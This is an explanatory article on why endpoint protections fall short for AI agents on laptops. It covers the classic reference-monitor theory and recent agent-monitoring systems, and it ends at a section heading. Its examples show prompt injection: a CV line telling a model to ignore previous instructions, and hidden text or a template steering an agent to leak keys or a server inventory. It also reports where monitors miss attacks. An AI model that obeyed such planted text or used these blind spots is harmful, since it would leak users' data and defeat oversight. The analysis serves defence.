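# Why endpoint and application security falls short for AI agents on user devices

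## What guards a user's device, and what does an AI agent do on it?

Endpoint security protects the devices people work on, such as laptops, desktops and phones, which are called endpoints because they sit at the edge of an organisation's network. The field developed around a fairly stable view of the threat, in which an attacker gets hostile software onto a machine or takes over software already there. The defender tries to keep that software out, limit what it can reach, or detect and stop it.

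Since about 2025, a different sort of program, the AI agent, has become common on the same machines. An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, such as opening files, running commands or sending messages, and tools carry them out. The user wants the agent there and usually gave it the task. Whether the older protections still work on an agent depends on what each one checks and when.

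### The protections already on the device

Antivirus software is the most familiar protection on a user's device. The glossary of the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2020), defines it as a program that monitors a computer or network for all major types of malware (hostile software) and prevents or contains the incidents malware causes. Classic antivirus checks whether a file matches a signature, which is a pattern, such as a run of bytes, that analysts have extracted from known malware. It usually does this when the file arrives or someone tries to open it.

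Endpoint detection and response (EDR) came later, to catch attacks that match no signature. Microsoft's *What is endpoint detection and response (EDR)?* explains that an EDR product watches running programs, file changes, network connections and user behaviour, builds a baseline of normal activity and flags departures from it. The standard example is a program that suddenly starts encrypting files in bulk, as ransomware does. The product, or an analyst using it, can then stop the program or cut the device off from the network. EDR checks whether activity looks like an attack, mostly once the activity is under way. The documentation for Microsoft's own EDR product describes detections as "near real-time", with alerts going to an analyst, and adds that the product is not meant to record every operation on the device.

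File permissions are part of the operating system and predate both. Each file has a record of which user accounts may read or change it, and each running program has the identity of the account that started it. To open a file, a program must send a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel checks whether the account may open the file when it receives the request. Designers built this check for computers shared by several people, so it protects a person's files from other users but not from programs running under that person's own account.

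An application sandbox limits which files, network addresses and other resources a program can reach. The rules are set before the program starts, and the system applies them at each access. On a phone, for example, a game cannot read a banking app's data just because both belong to the same owner. Phones sandbox nearly every app, but many laptop programs run without a sandbox, including most of the command-line tools that developers use.

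Permission prompts let the user decide whether an app can access the microphone, the device's location or a folder. The device typically shows the prompt when the app first requests access, then saves the answer for later requests.

### One pass through an agent's loop

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on monitoring agents, gives a small example with an agent that could run on a laptop. The user asks the agent to post a harmless status report, `report.txt`, to an outside site. The project folder also holds `servers.csv`, the company's confidential inventory. The agent may read the inventory for local checks but must not send it out.

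What happens after the user types the request? Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the machinery of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents work in much the same way. The program on the laptop is the harness: it runs the loop, passes on the model's requests and returns the results. The model itself usually runs on a provider's servers. One pass goes like this:

1. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model will see. In Codex this includes standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a note of the current folder and the user's request.
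2. The harness sends the context to the model, and the model produces either a message for the user or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request to the harness to do something, here perhaps to run `cat report.txt`, the command that prints the file.
3. The harness executes the call. The model touches nothing on the laptop; the harness starts the command, and the operating system sees an ordinary program opening a file.
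4. The harness appends the output, in this case the text of the report, to the context.
5. The harness sends the longer context back, and the model chooses again. It might check a figure in the report against `servers.csv`, or it might go straight to the upload.

The loop stops when the model produces a message instead of a tool call. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls for a single user request before reaching that point.

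In Codex, each new prompt contains the whole previous prompt with the latest results added at the end. Once the agent has read the inventory, the inventory's contents are in the same context as the user's instructions and can affect every later choice. When the context nears its maximum length, the harness replaces it with a summary. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation can get lost. If the user began with "keep the inventory private", that instruction is just another sentence in the context, and the summary may omit it.

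Security writers often contrast agents with "deterministic" software. For device protection, the relevant sense of the word is that a program's possible behaviour is largely fixed by the time someone installs it, which is looser than the strict sense of always giving the same output for the same input. A photo editor may do odd things with a damaged image, but its developers wrote every operation it has, and a patient reviewer could list them. There are exceptions, since browsers run scripts from websites and office documents can contain small programs. An agent's harness is ordinary code in this sense too, but it does not specify the order of actions. The model picks each action based on text it reads while running, and if one of its tools is a command line, it can do nearly anything the machine can do. Making the model perfectly repeatable would not help much, because nobody knows in advance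 what text it will read.

Many agents accept "skills", packages of written instructions for a kind of task. Even with a skill installed, the model still decides at run time which tools to call, so one skill can lead to different calls depending on the task, the model and whatever else is in the context. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) points out that people commonly mistake a skill for a fixed workflow.

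### The agents people run, and whose access they use

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex work in a project folder, largely through the command line. If a user asks Claude Code to fix failing tests, it might run them, read the errors, search for the relevant files, edit those files and run the tests again. The user opens the session and can interrupt it.

Desktop assistants bring the same loop to people who do not program. Claude Desktop, for example, can sort a downloads folder or write and save a document. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of how to find unapproved agents on company machines, notes that such tools are spreading to analysts, marketers and managers.

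Always-running personal agents work without anyone at the keyboard. The best known is OpenClaw, released in November 2025. Pirch and colleagues describe these agents as waiting in an endless loop and starting work when a message arrives, a timer fires or a periodic "heartbeat" triggers them. They hold credentials for the owner's online accounts and can extend themselves by installing third-party skills or changing their own code. Pirch and colleagues consider their attack surface broader than that of coding agents, whose makers control the tools and working environment more tightly.

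Some agents run entirely in a provider's cloud. They leave no trace on the laptop and raise different problems.

AI agents normally run with the user's own access. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Code can do anything the user can do from the command line. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of agents' source code, finds the same for agents like OpenClaw and adds that every stage inside the agent holds those full privileges, so no internal boundary contains a fault in one component. Products do add limits, such as asking before a command runs or confining commands to one folder. But the agent still runs under the user's account, so when it tries to open `servers.csv`, the file-permission check passes because the user may read that file.

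Much of an agent's reach beyond its built-in tools comes through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. The MCP project compares it to a USB-C port, which connects many kinds of equipment with one kind of plug. The agent connects to MCP servers, programs that each offer a set of tools. Many of these servers run on the user's laptop, where the agent's harness launches them in the background. One server lets Claude Desktop read, create, move and search for files in folders that the user has listed. The MCP setup guide for this server warns that it runs with the user's account permissions and can perform any file operation the user could perform by hand.

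These tools increasingly take actions as well as look up information. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, in which tools that change something in the world rose from 27% to 65% of usage.

The available figures on how common AI agents and their tools are on work devices come mostly from vendors, who have an interest in the answer. Canale and Soulis cite one vendor's measurement of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. The share is surely lower among office staff in general. CNews' *Bi.Zone* (2026) reports that the Russian security vendor Bi.Zone found signs of AI agents at up to 72% of organisations. A single laptop may be enough to put an organisation in that count, and installation is a poor guide to use: Codex and the coding tool Cursor each accounted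 for 24% by presence, but by measured activity Codex had 54% and Cursor 12%. It seems safe to say that agents are ordinary on developers' machines, but the evidence for everyone else is thinner.

### Prompt injection

An agent acts on what it reads, and much of that comes from strangers. Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, means planting text in material an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may do so. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it "agent hijacking" when the planted text leads an agent to take harmful actions.

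David C's title makes a comparison with an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent that attack by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, because a model's whole context is one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), from which it predicts the next. Developers can make an attack harder by marking some passages as data or training the model to give the user's instructions priority. David C thinks they may never eliminate the vulnerability completely, and that designers should work on limiting the damage instead. This is an argument from how the models work, not a proof, but vendors appear to accept it in practice. Microsoft states in its documentation for a product that scans agents' inputs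 for such attacks that local agents "can't reliably separate trusted content from hidden instructions".

In an example from Microsoft, a coding agent fetches a project's documentation to answer a question. Hidden text on the page tells the agent to read the local `.env` file, where developers often keep passwords and keys, and post the contents to an outside address. David C calls a system open to this attack an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program led to use its own legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. In this example, the agent would be using its access to the `.env` file for whoever wrote the web page, who cannot open the file directly.

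The status report can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the agent consults a template that someone outside the company wrote, and the template contains an instruction to include the full server list "for verification". The agent reads `servers.csv`, which the user allowed, copies the contents into `report.txt`, and posts the report, which the user asked for. The same kind of leak can happen without an attacker. Sistla and colleagues count misalignment, where the model's choices depart from what the user wants, as another cause, and a model might include the list because it makes the report more complete. In both cases the upload command is identical to the one that would have sent the harmless version.

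## What do these protections assume about software?

Engineers developed file permissions, sandboxes and detection products decades apart, but all three make much the same assumptions about software. They assume that a person chooses a program for some purpose, that its developers have fixed what it can do, and that it then does roughly that. This view can be divided into six assumptions, each of which fits AI agents poorly or not at all.

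### The reference monitor

Much of what these protections assume about software dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then, defenders had mainly kept outsiders away from the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) considered a malicious user who has a legitimate account and can write and run any program. Keeping outsiders away does not stop that user, so the defence has to be in whatever controls running programs.

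Anderson proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The list works like a table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and entries such as "read" and "write". The monitor has to meet three requirements:

- Other programs cannot tamper with it. If they could, its decisions would mean nothing.
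- The system invokes it on every reference. Any program that can skip the check has become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standard.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

These requirements are demanding. GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, ran on hardware that confined each program to its own area of memory, but the hardware suspended that check whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify and testers had already broken into it several times.

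*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out design principles that security engineers still cite. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object and being wary of reusing the result of an earlier check. Least privilege means giving every program and every user only the privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error.

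Both principles still apply to agents. When an agent opens a file, the request goes through the kernel like any other program's. But even a perfect monitor only enforces the table it has, and whoever decides what goes in that table relies on assumptions about software.

### A program's identity shows whether to trust it

Antivirus signatures identify bad files, while an allowlist names the programs that may run and blocks the rest. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), written for NIST, compares ways to identify a program. A file's name is weak evidence, because an attacker can give malware the name of something harmless. The publisher's digital signature is better, especially together with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Allowlists can stop previously unseen malware. They are most practical on centrally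 managed machines with what the guide calls a "consistent application workload", and the easiest case is a kiosk that runs one web browser.

These protections work because approving a file more or less approves its behaviour. For an agent, the file is the harness. The same harness, with the same hash and signature, can post a harmless status report or the company's server inventory, depending on the text the model has read. The provider can also replace the model on its own servers without changing anything on the laptop. An allowlist can still control whether Claude Code may run on a machine, but not what it does once it is running.

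### Normal behaviour is stable enough to learn

The baselines in EDR products have an academic precursor in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996). Forrest and colleagues recorded the system calls a program made while working normally. For each call, they noted which calls followed it one place later, two places later and so on, up to a small limit. If the program opened a file and immediately read it, they added "read, one place after open" to a database. They then took a new recording and counted the pairs in it that were missing from the database.

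They tested the method mainly on `sendmail`, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 artificial messages, varying the length, contents, forwarding and anything else they thought might matter. These produced over 1.5 million system calls, but with a window of six calls the database had only about 1,500 entries. They estimated that this was 0.00005% of all possible patterns, but noted that `sendmail` could probably never produce many of the others. The method clearly distinguished other programs from `sendmail`. About 9% of the pairs from `ls`, which lists files, were missing from `sendmail`'s database, as were about 32% of those from the file-transfer program `ftp`. The method also detected several known attacks.

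Normal behaviour was so compact partly because, as Forrest and colleagues point out, a program's text determines the orders in which it can make system calls. They also deliberately chose privileged system programs, which do a limited range of things and change little over time. They note that the method fails if every possible sequence turns up in normal use, because then nothing can look abnormal.

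An agent with a command line is much closer to that condition. The harness probably has regular habits, such as contacting the model provider and starting a shell, but what the agent does in the shell depends on the task. It might compile a program on Monday, rename four hundred photographs on Tuesday, and on Wednesday read server logs and connect to machines it has never contacted. A baseline learned on Monday would flag Tuesday's work, and one that covered the whole week would allow a great deal. Finding out how serious this problem is in practice would require testing real detection products, which record more than the 1996 method did. That method ignored the details of each call, so opening `report.txt` and `servers.csv` counted as the same event.

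Forrest and colleagues also expected difficulty detecting an intruder using someone else's password, because the intruder would use ordinary programs in ordinary ways. A hijacked agent is much like that intruder.

### Someone can list in advance what a program needs

A sandbox depends on a list of what a program is allowed to do. *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* (Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues, 1996) describes Janus, an early sandbox for the programs that web browsers launched to display downloaded documents. One such program was `ghostscript`, a PostScript viewer. PostScript is a full programming language, and older versions of `ghostscript` let a malicious document start other programs and read or change the user's files. An attacker who took over the viewer had every privilege of the account it ran under.

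Janus intercepted the viewer's system calls and checked them against rules in a configuration file. The line `path allow read,write /tmp/*` let the viewer read and write files in the temporary folder. Janus refused any call that no rule allowed, so a forgotten rule would break the viewer instead of exposing the user. The sample policy gave a viewer one working folder, read access to a few shared files, and a network connection only to the screen display. In lecture notes for *Advanced Topics in Operating Systems*, Brewer (1998), one of Janus's designers, gave the goal as "safety not correctness", meaning that the program may be full of bugs as long as it cannot hurt anything.

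This works well for a document viewer, which needs the same few things every day. Writing the lists was still tedious, so Acharya and Raje's *MAPbox* grouped programs into classes by behaviour to make it easier. Phone permissions use the same kind of list, with broader entries such as "microphone" or "location".

The access a coding agent needs depends on what the user asks next. One request may require running the test suite, another downloading a package from the internet, and another reading a database password. A list of permissions that covers every likely request would give the agent access to most of the machine. A list for a single request can be much shorter, which is a real improvement, but it may not be enough. To post the status report, for example, the agent needs to read `report.txt`, read `servers.csv` for its checks, edit the report and connect to the outside site, and the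 leak requires only those same permissions.

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a monitor for agents, argues that a user's intent can rarely be specified in full ahead of time. In its example, an agent setting up a software project finds a guide that tells it to install a hook, a script that runs automatically whenever someone commits a change. A rule allowing hooks would let an attacker plant one, but banning them would break setup for the many legitimate projects that need them.

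### Whatever runs under the user's account does what the user wants

In Anderson's design, the monitor limits a program to what an authority has permitted for "the user on whose behalf the program is executed". The monitor has no access to the user's wishes, so it has to use the account's permissions as a proxy for them. This works well for a text editor because the editor saves a file when the user clicks "save".

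Saltzer and Schroeder already saw a gap in these protections: a borrowed program runs with all of the borrower's access, so the borrower needs some trust in whoever supplied it. They discussed confinement as a remedy, which lets the program use data but not release it. They doubted that confinement could be complete on a shared machine, because a program can leak information subtly, such as by varying how heavily it uses memory.

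Users may have good reason to trust an agent's supplier, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, but prompt injection still lets a stranger steer the agent. The agent then becomes a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority. Strict confinement is an awkward solution because it can also block what the user asked the agent to send out.

Pirch and colleagues compare agents with operating systems and liken the language model to the user, an untrusted actor whose requests the system should check. That seems right, and the Air Force panel would have recognized the idea. But on an ordinary laptop the model and the actual user share an account. The table has one row for both, so the kernel cannot give them different access to a file.

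### Consequential choices are rare enough for a person to confirm

Designers traditionally have a person make decisions that are too delicate for a fixed rule. Saltzer and Schroeder use "prescript" for a rule that must be satisfied before access is granted, to create an "opportunity for human judgment about the need for access". Their examples include a day's cooling-off period and a requirement that a second person request the same change. These rules were meant for changes to access lists, which are infrequent. Permission prompts on phones are also infrequent, because the user usually answers once per app for each resource.

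An agent makes tool calls far more often. If a task takes 300 of them and the user spends ten seconds checking each, the checking takes 50 minutes, and many users would rather have done the work themselves. Products therefore let the user approve all future commands of a given type. Under the principle of complete mediation, such remembered approvals are suspect, because the user judged one command in one context and the approval now applies in contexts the user has not seen.

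Even a patient user has trouble telling which calls are consequential. Copying rows from `servers.csv` into `report.txt` edits a local file, but it becomes a leak three steps later when the agent uploads the report.

### Instructions and data arrive by separate routes

Anderson's table uses "read" and "write" for data and "execute" for programs. Much of device security depends on this distinction, which lets a person open a stranger's file without running anything in it. Allowlists, for instance, check programs when they start but don't restrict what text people open.

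A file can change an agent's behavior just by being read. The poisoned template in the status-report example is a plain text file. The agent opens it with "read" permission and the operating system never executes it, yet it changes which commands the agent runs next. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used personal agents and found that all four put trusted and untrusted text into the same context. Security is a main design goal of one of them, IronClaw, so carelessness alone doesn't explain this.

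They also found that all four agents enforce their file-access rules at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text. This is a separate mistake that developers can correct. It violates the 1972 requirement that a program must not be able to alter the check applied to it. The shared context is harder to fix, because a rule that restricted reading as strictly as executing would leave the agent with very little it could read.

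### What a monitor can enforce from the past alone

A designer could drop all these assumptions and instead monitor everything the agent does, keeping a complete record. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows precisely what this can achieve when a monitor follows a program's steps as they happen and stops the program before a step that would violate the policy. Such a monitor has information about the program's past steps, but not about what it will do next or what it would have done in other circumstances.

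Treat an execution σ as a sequence of steps, and write A(σ) if the policy accepts it. A policy that this kind of monitor can enforce has to meet three conditions:

- A program satisfies the policy if A(σ) holds for each of its possible executions, taken separately.
- If A fails for a finite execution τ, it fails for every continuation of τ. The program might end at τ, so the monitor cannot let it pass in the hope that later steps will put things right.
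- If A fails for σ, it already fails after some finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, and informally they all have the form "this bad thing never happens". "Nobody waits more than ten minutes for the printer" is a safety property, but "nobody waits forever for the printer" is not, because however long someone has waited, the printer might still become free. Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. There are some safety properties that they cannot enforce.

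Schneider's example is a rule against sending a message after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states. In the first it allows everything, and after the first file read it moves to the second, where it refuses to send. This rule would stop the leak in the status report task, but it would also stop the task, because the agent has to read the report to post it. A narrower rule could refuse uploads after the agent has read `servers.csv`. That would also stop the leak, but it would block every harmless run in which the agent read the inventory to check a figure, as the user said it could.

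The user wants nothing from the inventory to influence what leaves the machine. This is an information-flow policy, and it fails the first condition. Whether the upload depends on the inventory is partly a matter of what the agent would have uploaded if the inventory had been different, which no single execution can show. A monitor can only enforce a stricter policy, which will block some harmless work. Hempel and colleagues draw the same conclusion for agents: a monitor that must allow or refuse each action on the spot will either block some harmless actions or allow some harmful ones.

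Schneider also notes a practical problem for least privilege: operating systems describe activity in terms of files, processes and connections, which are coarse terms for stating the minimum access a task needs. The kernel can distinguish `report.txt` from `servers.csv`, but it can't determine whether a file contains only a status report or also has an inventory pasted into it.

### Is any of this new?

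A sceptic could accept all of the above and reply that security engineers have dealt with the same problem for thirty years. Ioannidis and Bellovin observed in *Building a Secure Web Browser* (2001) that browsers had become prime targets because they process unauthenticated data from the network, often with active content in it. Office macros put programs inside documents. In the 1990s, `ghostscript` ran code from strangers' documents with the user's full authority.

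Identity checks had weaknesses too. According to Microsoft's *Script enforcement with Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC)*, an allowlist that admits a script engine that doesn't support the company's checks implicitly admits every script the engine runs. Many third-party Python engines lack this support. Attackers also use legitimate tools already on the machine, such as `powershell.exe` and `msbuild.exe`, to get around application control, and Microsoft recommends blocking these tools unless the business needs them.

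Pirch and colleagues argue that agents and operating systems face very similar problems in isolating resources, separating privileges and controlling communication, and that established techniques would mitigate many of the vulnerabilities they found.

The sceptic is right that nearly all of these assumptions, taken one at a time, had failed before agents arrived, and that the old remedies still help. A person who runs an agent without a sandbox and gives it every password they own is ignoring security advice from 1975, and existing theory can explain any harm that results.

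But in the older cases, defenders could usually repair the assumption by removing an ability that most users did not care about. Janus could cut a document viewer off from the user's files because nobody wanted a viewer to search through them. An office can switch off macros and lose the use of a few spreadsheets. Windows can run an unapproved PowerShell script in a mode with fewer features. People install an agent, by contrast, because it chooses actions in response to whatever it reads. Pirch and colleagues conclude that some agent capabilities remain insecure by design.

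An agent also has an unusual combination of features. It makes open-ended choices continuously, takes direction from text that strangers may have written, and has the user's full authority throughout. Older software generally had only some of these features. A web page's scripts come from strangers and run all day, but a modern browser keeps them away from the user's files. A maintenance script may have full authority, but its author fixed the steps, and an analyst who finds it can read them. An attacker at a PowerShell prompt makes open-ended choices but has to get into the machine first, whereas writing a persuasive paragraph somewhere an agent will look can be enough to steer it.

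The closest precedent for an agent is probably the user, who also makes open-ended choices with full authority and is sometimes fooled by messages from strangers. Device security never really solved that problem. It concentrated on software and relied on training, workplace rules and people's fairly slow pace to manage the risks of human judgement. An agent brings the same kind of judgement into a program that acts much faster than a person, and file-permission checks still treat its choices as the user's own.

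## Why can endpoint detection not tell a good agent action from a bad one?

File permissions allow almost everything an agent does under the user's account. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) seems more likely to catch a hijacked agent because it monitors what programs do, and it may succeed if the agent does something crude. But EDR records events rather than the text an agent reads and writes, and that text is mostly what separates a good action from a bad one.

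### From events to alerts

EDR gets its information from a sensor, a program on the device that collects reports of activity from the operating system. Microsoft's sensor covers programs, files, network connections, logins, changes to the registry (the Windows settings database) and some activity inside the kernel and memory manager. Each event becomes a short record. If an agent runs `cat report.txt`, the record typically contains the time, the user account, the program, its full command line and the program that started it.

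That last detail lets the product build a process tree, which shows which program started which. The tree is often more informative than any single event. A command shell is an ordinary program, but it is suspicious when a word processor starts it, because documents rarely need a shell and malicious macros often do.

The sensor sends its records to a server, which checks them using rules and statistical models. A rule describes a known bad pattern, such as a word processor starting a shell or one program injecting code into another. The models compare new activity with the baseline. Microsoft adds threat intelligence, meaning information about the tools and techniques attackers currently use.

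Slightly odd events happen all day on a busy machine, so security products combine them. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a typical pipeline, in which a central manager groups related events into an incident. The manager adds the machine's identity, a rule-based severity score and, when possible, the attacker's likely tactic from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods.

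An analyst then opens the incident, examines the process tree and searches older records to find when the incident began. Microsoft keeps these records for six months for this purpose. If the incident looks real, the analyst stops the program or isolates the device.

Endpoint detection works well against ransomware because the activity itself is strong evidence of an attack. Hardly anyone has a good reason to encrypt ten thousand of their own files in a few minutes, so the product can flag it without any information about intent.

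### The semantic gap

In the status-report task, suppose the agent reads `report.txt` and the confidential `servers.csv`, corrects a server count in the report and uploads the report to the outside site. A detailed EDR log would show the harness starting a shell, reads of both files, a write to `report.txt` and a connection to the site.

Now suppose a poisoned template leads the agent to paste the whole inventory into the report before uploading it. The log shows the same reads, write and connection. The upload is bigger, but reports get longer for many reasons.

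To tell the runs apart, an analyst would want the user's request, the template, the text the agent put in the report and perhaps the model's reasoning. These pass through the harness's memory and travel to the model provider over an encrypted connection, and none of them is an operating-system event. Researchers call this mismatch between low-level events and their meaning the semantic gap. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes it from experience at Uber: EDR records that an agent wrote a file, but not the prompt that led to the write, the agent's reasoning or the tools it called through MCP.

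In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise a ticket in Jira, a system for tracking work. The agent reads the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and then makes a web request. These actions look very suspicious to anyone who knows what the user asked for. To an observer who can't see the request, they could look like a deployment, since an agent asked to update a server may well read an SSH key and connect to the internet.

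One way to narrow the gap is to record both sides and match them up. *AgentSight* (2025) does this with eBPF, a Linux facility for running small monitoring programs inside the kernel. Its probes copy prompts and responses at the encryption library, where the text is still readable, and also record system calls and new processes. It then links a model response to an action using three clues:

- the process tree, which connects a command to the agent that started it, even through several intermediate programs;
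- timing, since an action just after a response probably follows from it;
- matching text, such as a filename that appears both in the response and in a system call.

The process tree is solid evidence of which program acted. The other two clues, timing and matching names, support reasonable guesses, but they should be less reliable when an agent writes a script that runs ten minutes later on files the response never named. Even a correct link only explains where an action came from. AgentSight passes the linked events to a second language model to decide whether the action was acceptable.

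*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that defenders should inspect an agent's instructions instead of reconstructing them from logs afterwards. The argument uses mutual information, written I(X;Y), which measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Let G be the attacker's goal, P the prompt that reaches the agent, E what the agent and its tools then do, and L the resulting log. If each stage depends on the attacker only through the stage before it, the chain is G → P → E → L, and a standard theorem gives

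I(G;L) ≤ I(G;P).

Processing can lose information about the attacker's goal but can't create any, so the log never holds more of it than the prompt did.

The inequality is right, but it doesn't show that a detector can extract the information, since a well-written malicious prompt looks like an ordinary request. The chain also no longer holds if the attacker controls one of the tools as well as the prompt. And a malicious prompt often causes no harm, because the file doesn't exist, the agent lacks access or the model refuses, all of which the paper acknowledges. A detector that judges prompts alone will therefore raise alarms about harm that never happens. It seems better to have both the text and the events.

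### Finding an agent is an easier problem

Some products now advertise that they "detect AI agents", which usually means that they detect whether an agent is present, not whether it is behaving well. A company needs to know this, because it can't set rules for software it doesn't know it has. But Canale and Soulis show that even an agent's presence is hard to detect from behaviour alone.

The paper's argument rests on "behavioural twins". It divides everything observable about a running program into behaviour and identity. Behaviour covers the shape of the process tree, file activity, and the number and timing of connections. Identity covers names, such as those of the product, its publisher and the remote service it contacts. Two programs are behavioural twins if they have the same behaviour but different identities. A detector that uses only behaviour must give both the same result. If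 one is an agent and the other isn't, the detector either misses the agent or raises a false alarm about its twin.

Twins are easy to build in practice. For example, a Python script might keep a connection to Anthropic's service and pass commands to a shell. Pointing it at Python's public package index instead makes it a plain automation script with the same process tree and timing. Ordinary developer tools are already close to being twins of agents. The command `npm install`, which installs JavaScript packages, downloads files over an encrypted connection and starts shells to run the packages' setup scripts.

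Canale and Soulis tested this on one Windows laptop with 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components that aren't agents (such as an MCP server running alone) and 9 benign workloads, 3 of which were twins. They ran everything five times. One behavioural rule flagged any language runtime, such as Python, that had an encrypted web connection and a shell among its descendant processes. A broader rule flagged any program with the same two features.

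The narrower rule found 9 of the 12 agents and the broader one found 10. Both flagged all three twins and `npm install`. Among the laptop's everyday software, the broader rule also flagged a code editor, Windows Explorer, and Claude Code, which is an actual agent.

The paper's program, Agent Detector, looks for the same kind of behaviour but also checks whether the remote service is a known AI provider. It found all 12 agents in most runs and flagged none of the benign workloads.

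Canale and Soulis acknowledge that this result looks better than it is. They had corrected two of the program's rules after seeing its mistakes on the same tests. The synthetic agents contacted real services with invalid keys, so no model answered them, and nearly all kept their connection and shell open constantly. With only 12 agents, a perfect score is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%. The false-alarm figures depend on how many twins Canale and Soulis chose to include, so a company can learn little from them about how often false alarms would occur on its own laptops.

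Agent Detector's misses may be more useful than its scores. It missed an agent that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary, one that ran for five seconds between scans, and one inside WSL 2, the virtual machine that Windows uses to run Linux programs. When an agent opened its connection only occasionally, 15 of 40 randomly timed scans detected it.

Agent Detector also had trouble identifying AI providers. Many of them share network addresses with unrelated websites, so it has to check Windows's temporary record of recent name lookups. In a test with four such providers, it could no longer identify any of the connections after five minutes, although all were still open. A company that scans hourly would usually miss these agents unless they left other traces.

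Continuous monitoring would help here. An EDR rule could flag a program that looks up an AI provider's address and then starts a shell, which would catch the five-second agent. A richer behavioural detector might also use an agent's timing, since a command starts immediately after the model's response finishes arriving. The twin argument doesn't rule this out, because a program with different timing isn't an exact twin. Canale and Soulis didn't test either idea.

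### Judging what the agent does

Even when a company knows which agents it has, telling a good action from a bad one is harder than telling an agent from its twin. An agent and its twin contact different services, but the two status-report runs involve the same agent, model provider and outside site, so they match in identity as well as behaviour. Agent Detector would correctly report the same approved agent in both cases, since it doesn't read content or try to judge actions.

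For some agents, a baseline of tool calls can work better than a baseline of system calls. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, studied agents with narrow jobs, including one that directs patients to hospital departments. This agent normally looks up symptom keywords, analyses the patient's description, and then recommends a department. TraceAegis learns this order from past runs, along with conditions on the content, so it can flag a run in which the agent skips the analysis or sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat clinic.

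The method was tested on two scenarios, healthcare and corporate purchasing, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs in each. It scored 0.93 and 0.96 on F1, a measure that combines the share of abnormal runs found with the share of alarms that were correct, where 1 is perfect. Those are good results for an agent that does one job, but a coding agent on a laptop doesn't work in a comparable order that the method could learn.

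Uber instead collects the missing context with a system called ADR (Agentic AI Detection and Response), which has run for over ten months and reached more than 7,200 computers, with over 10,000 agent sessions a day. Its sensor reads the conversation records that coding agents such as Cursor, Cline and Claude Code keep on the laptop, and reassembles each session without intercepting anything. It collects the user's prompts, the agent's recorded reasoning, its MCP tool calls with their arguments and results, and details of the MCP servers and software packages installed.

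Detection has two stages. A language model reads every session quickly and clears those that look plainly harmless. It passes the rest to a slower reasoning model, which can look up the source code of the tool the agent used, a library of known attack techniques, and the company's policies.

Li and colleagues tested ADR on 302 tasks, of which 42 were attacks. ADR found 28 of the attacks (67%) and raised no false alarms on the 260 benign tasks. Three earlier detectors each found between 8 and 17 attacks and raised 30 to 40 false alarms. ADR's results varied a lot by type of attack. It caught all five attempts to get around security controls but only one of five cases in which an agent abused permissions it legitimately had. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, but ADR may share this weakness with file permissions and EDR, which also struggle with misuse of legitimate access.

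Li and colleagues also removed parts of ADR to measure what each contributed. Without access to the tools' source code, ADR found only 57% of the attacks, the largest drop in these tests. This makes sense because a tool called `format_text` may do something other than format text, and neither the user's prompt nor the agent's reasoning would reveal it. Removing the quick first stage raised detection to about 80%, but caused two false alarms and required more computing. The first stage was therefore clearing some real attacks, even though it was designed to send anything doubtful on for further checks.

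ADR raised no false alarms in 260 tasks, which is impressive but compatible with a true rate of around 1%. At 10,000 sessions a day, that rate would mean about a hundred false alarms daily. The deployment gives a better idea of what analysts face. Of the alerts they reviewed, 34% were real problems, 17% were correct detections of harmless activity, such as Uber's own security testing, and 49% were false. Many of the false alerts came from long sessions involving large amounts of code. Li and colleagues say the system deliberately sends doubtful cases to a person. That seems reasonable, and it is quite tolerable for half the alerts to be false if there are few of them. Nobody knows what share of real attacks ADR catches in deployment, because there is no list of the ones it missed.

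#### The costs of collecting the context

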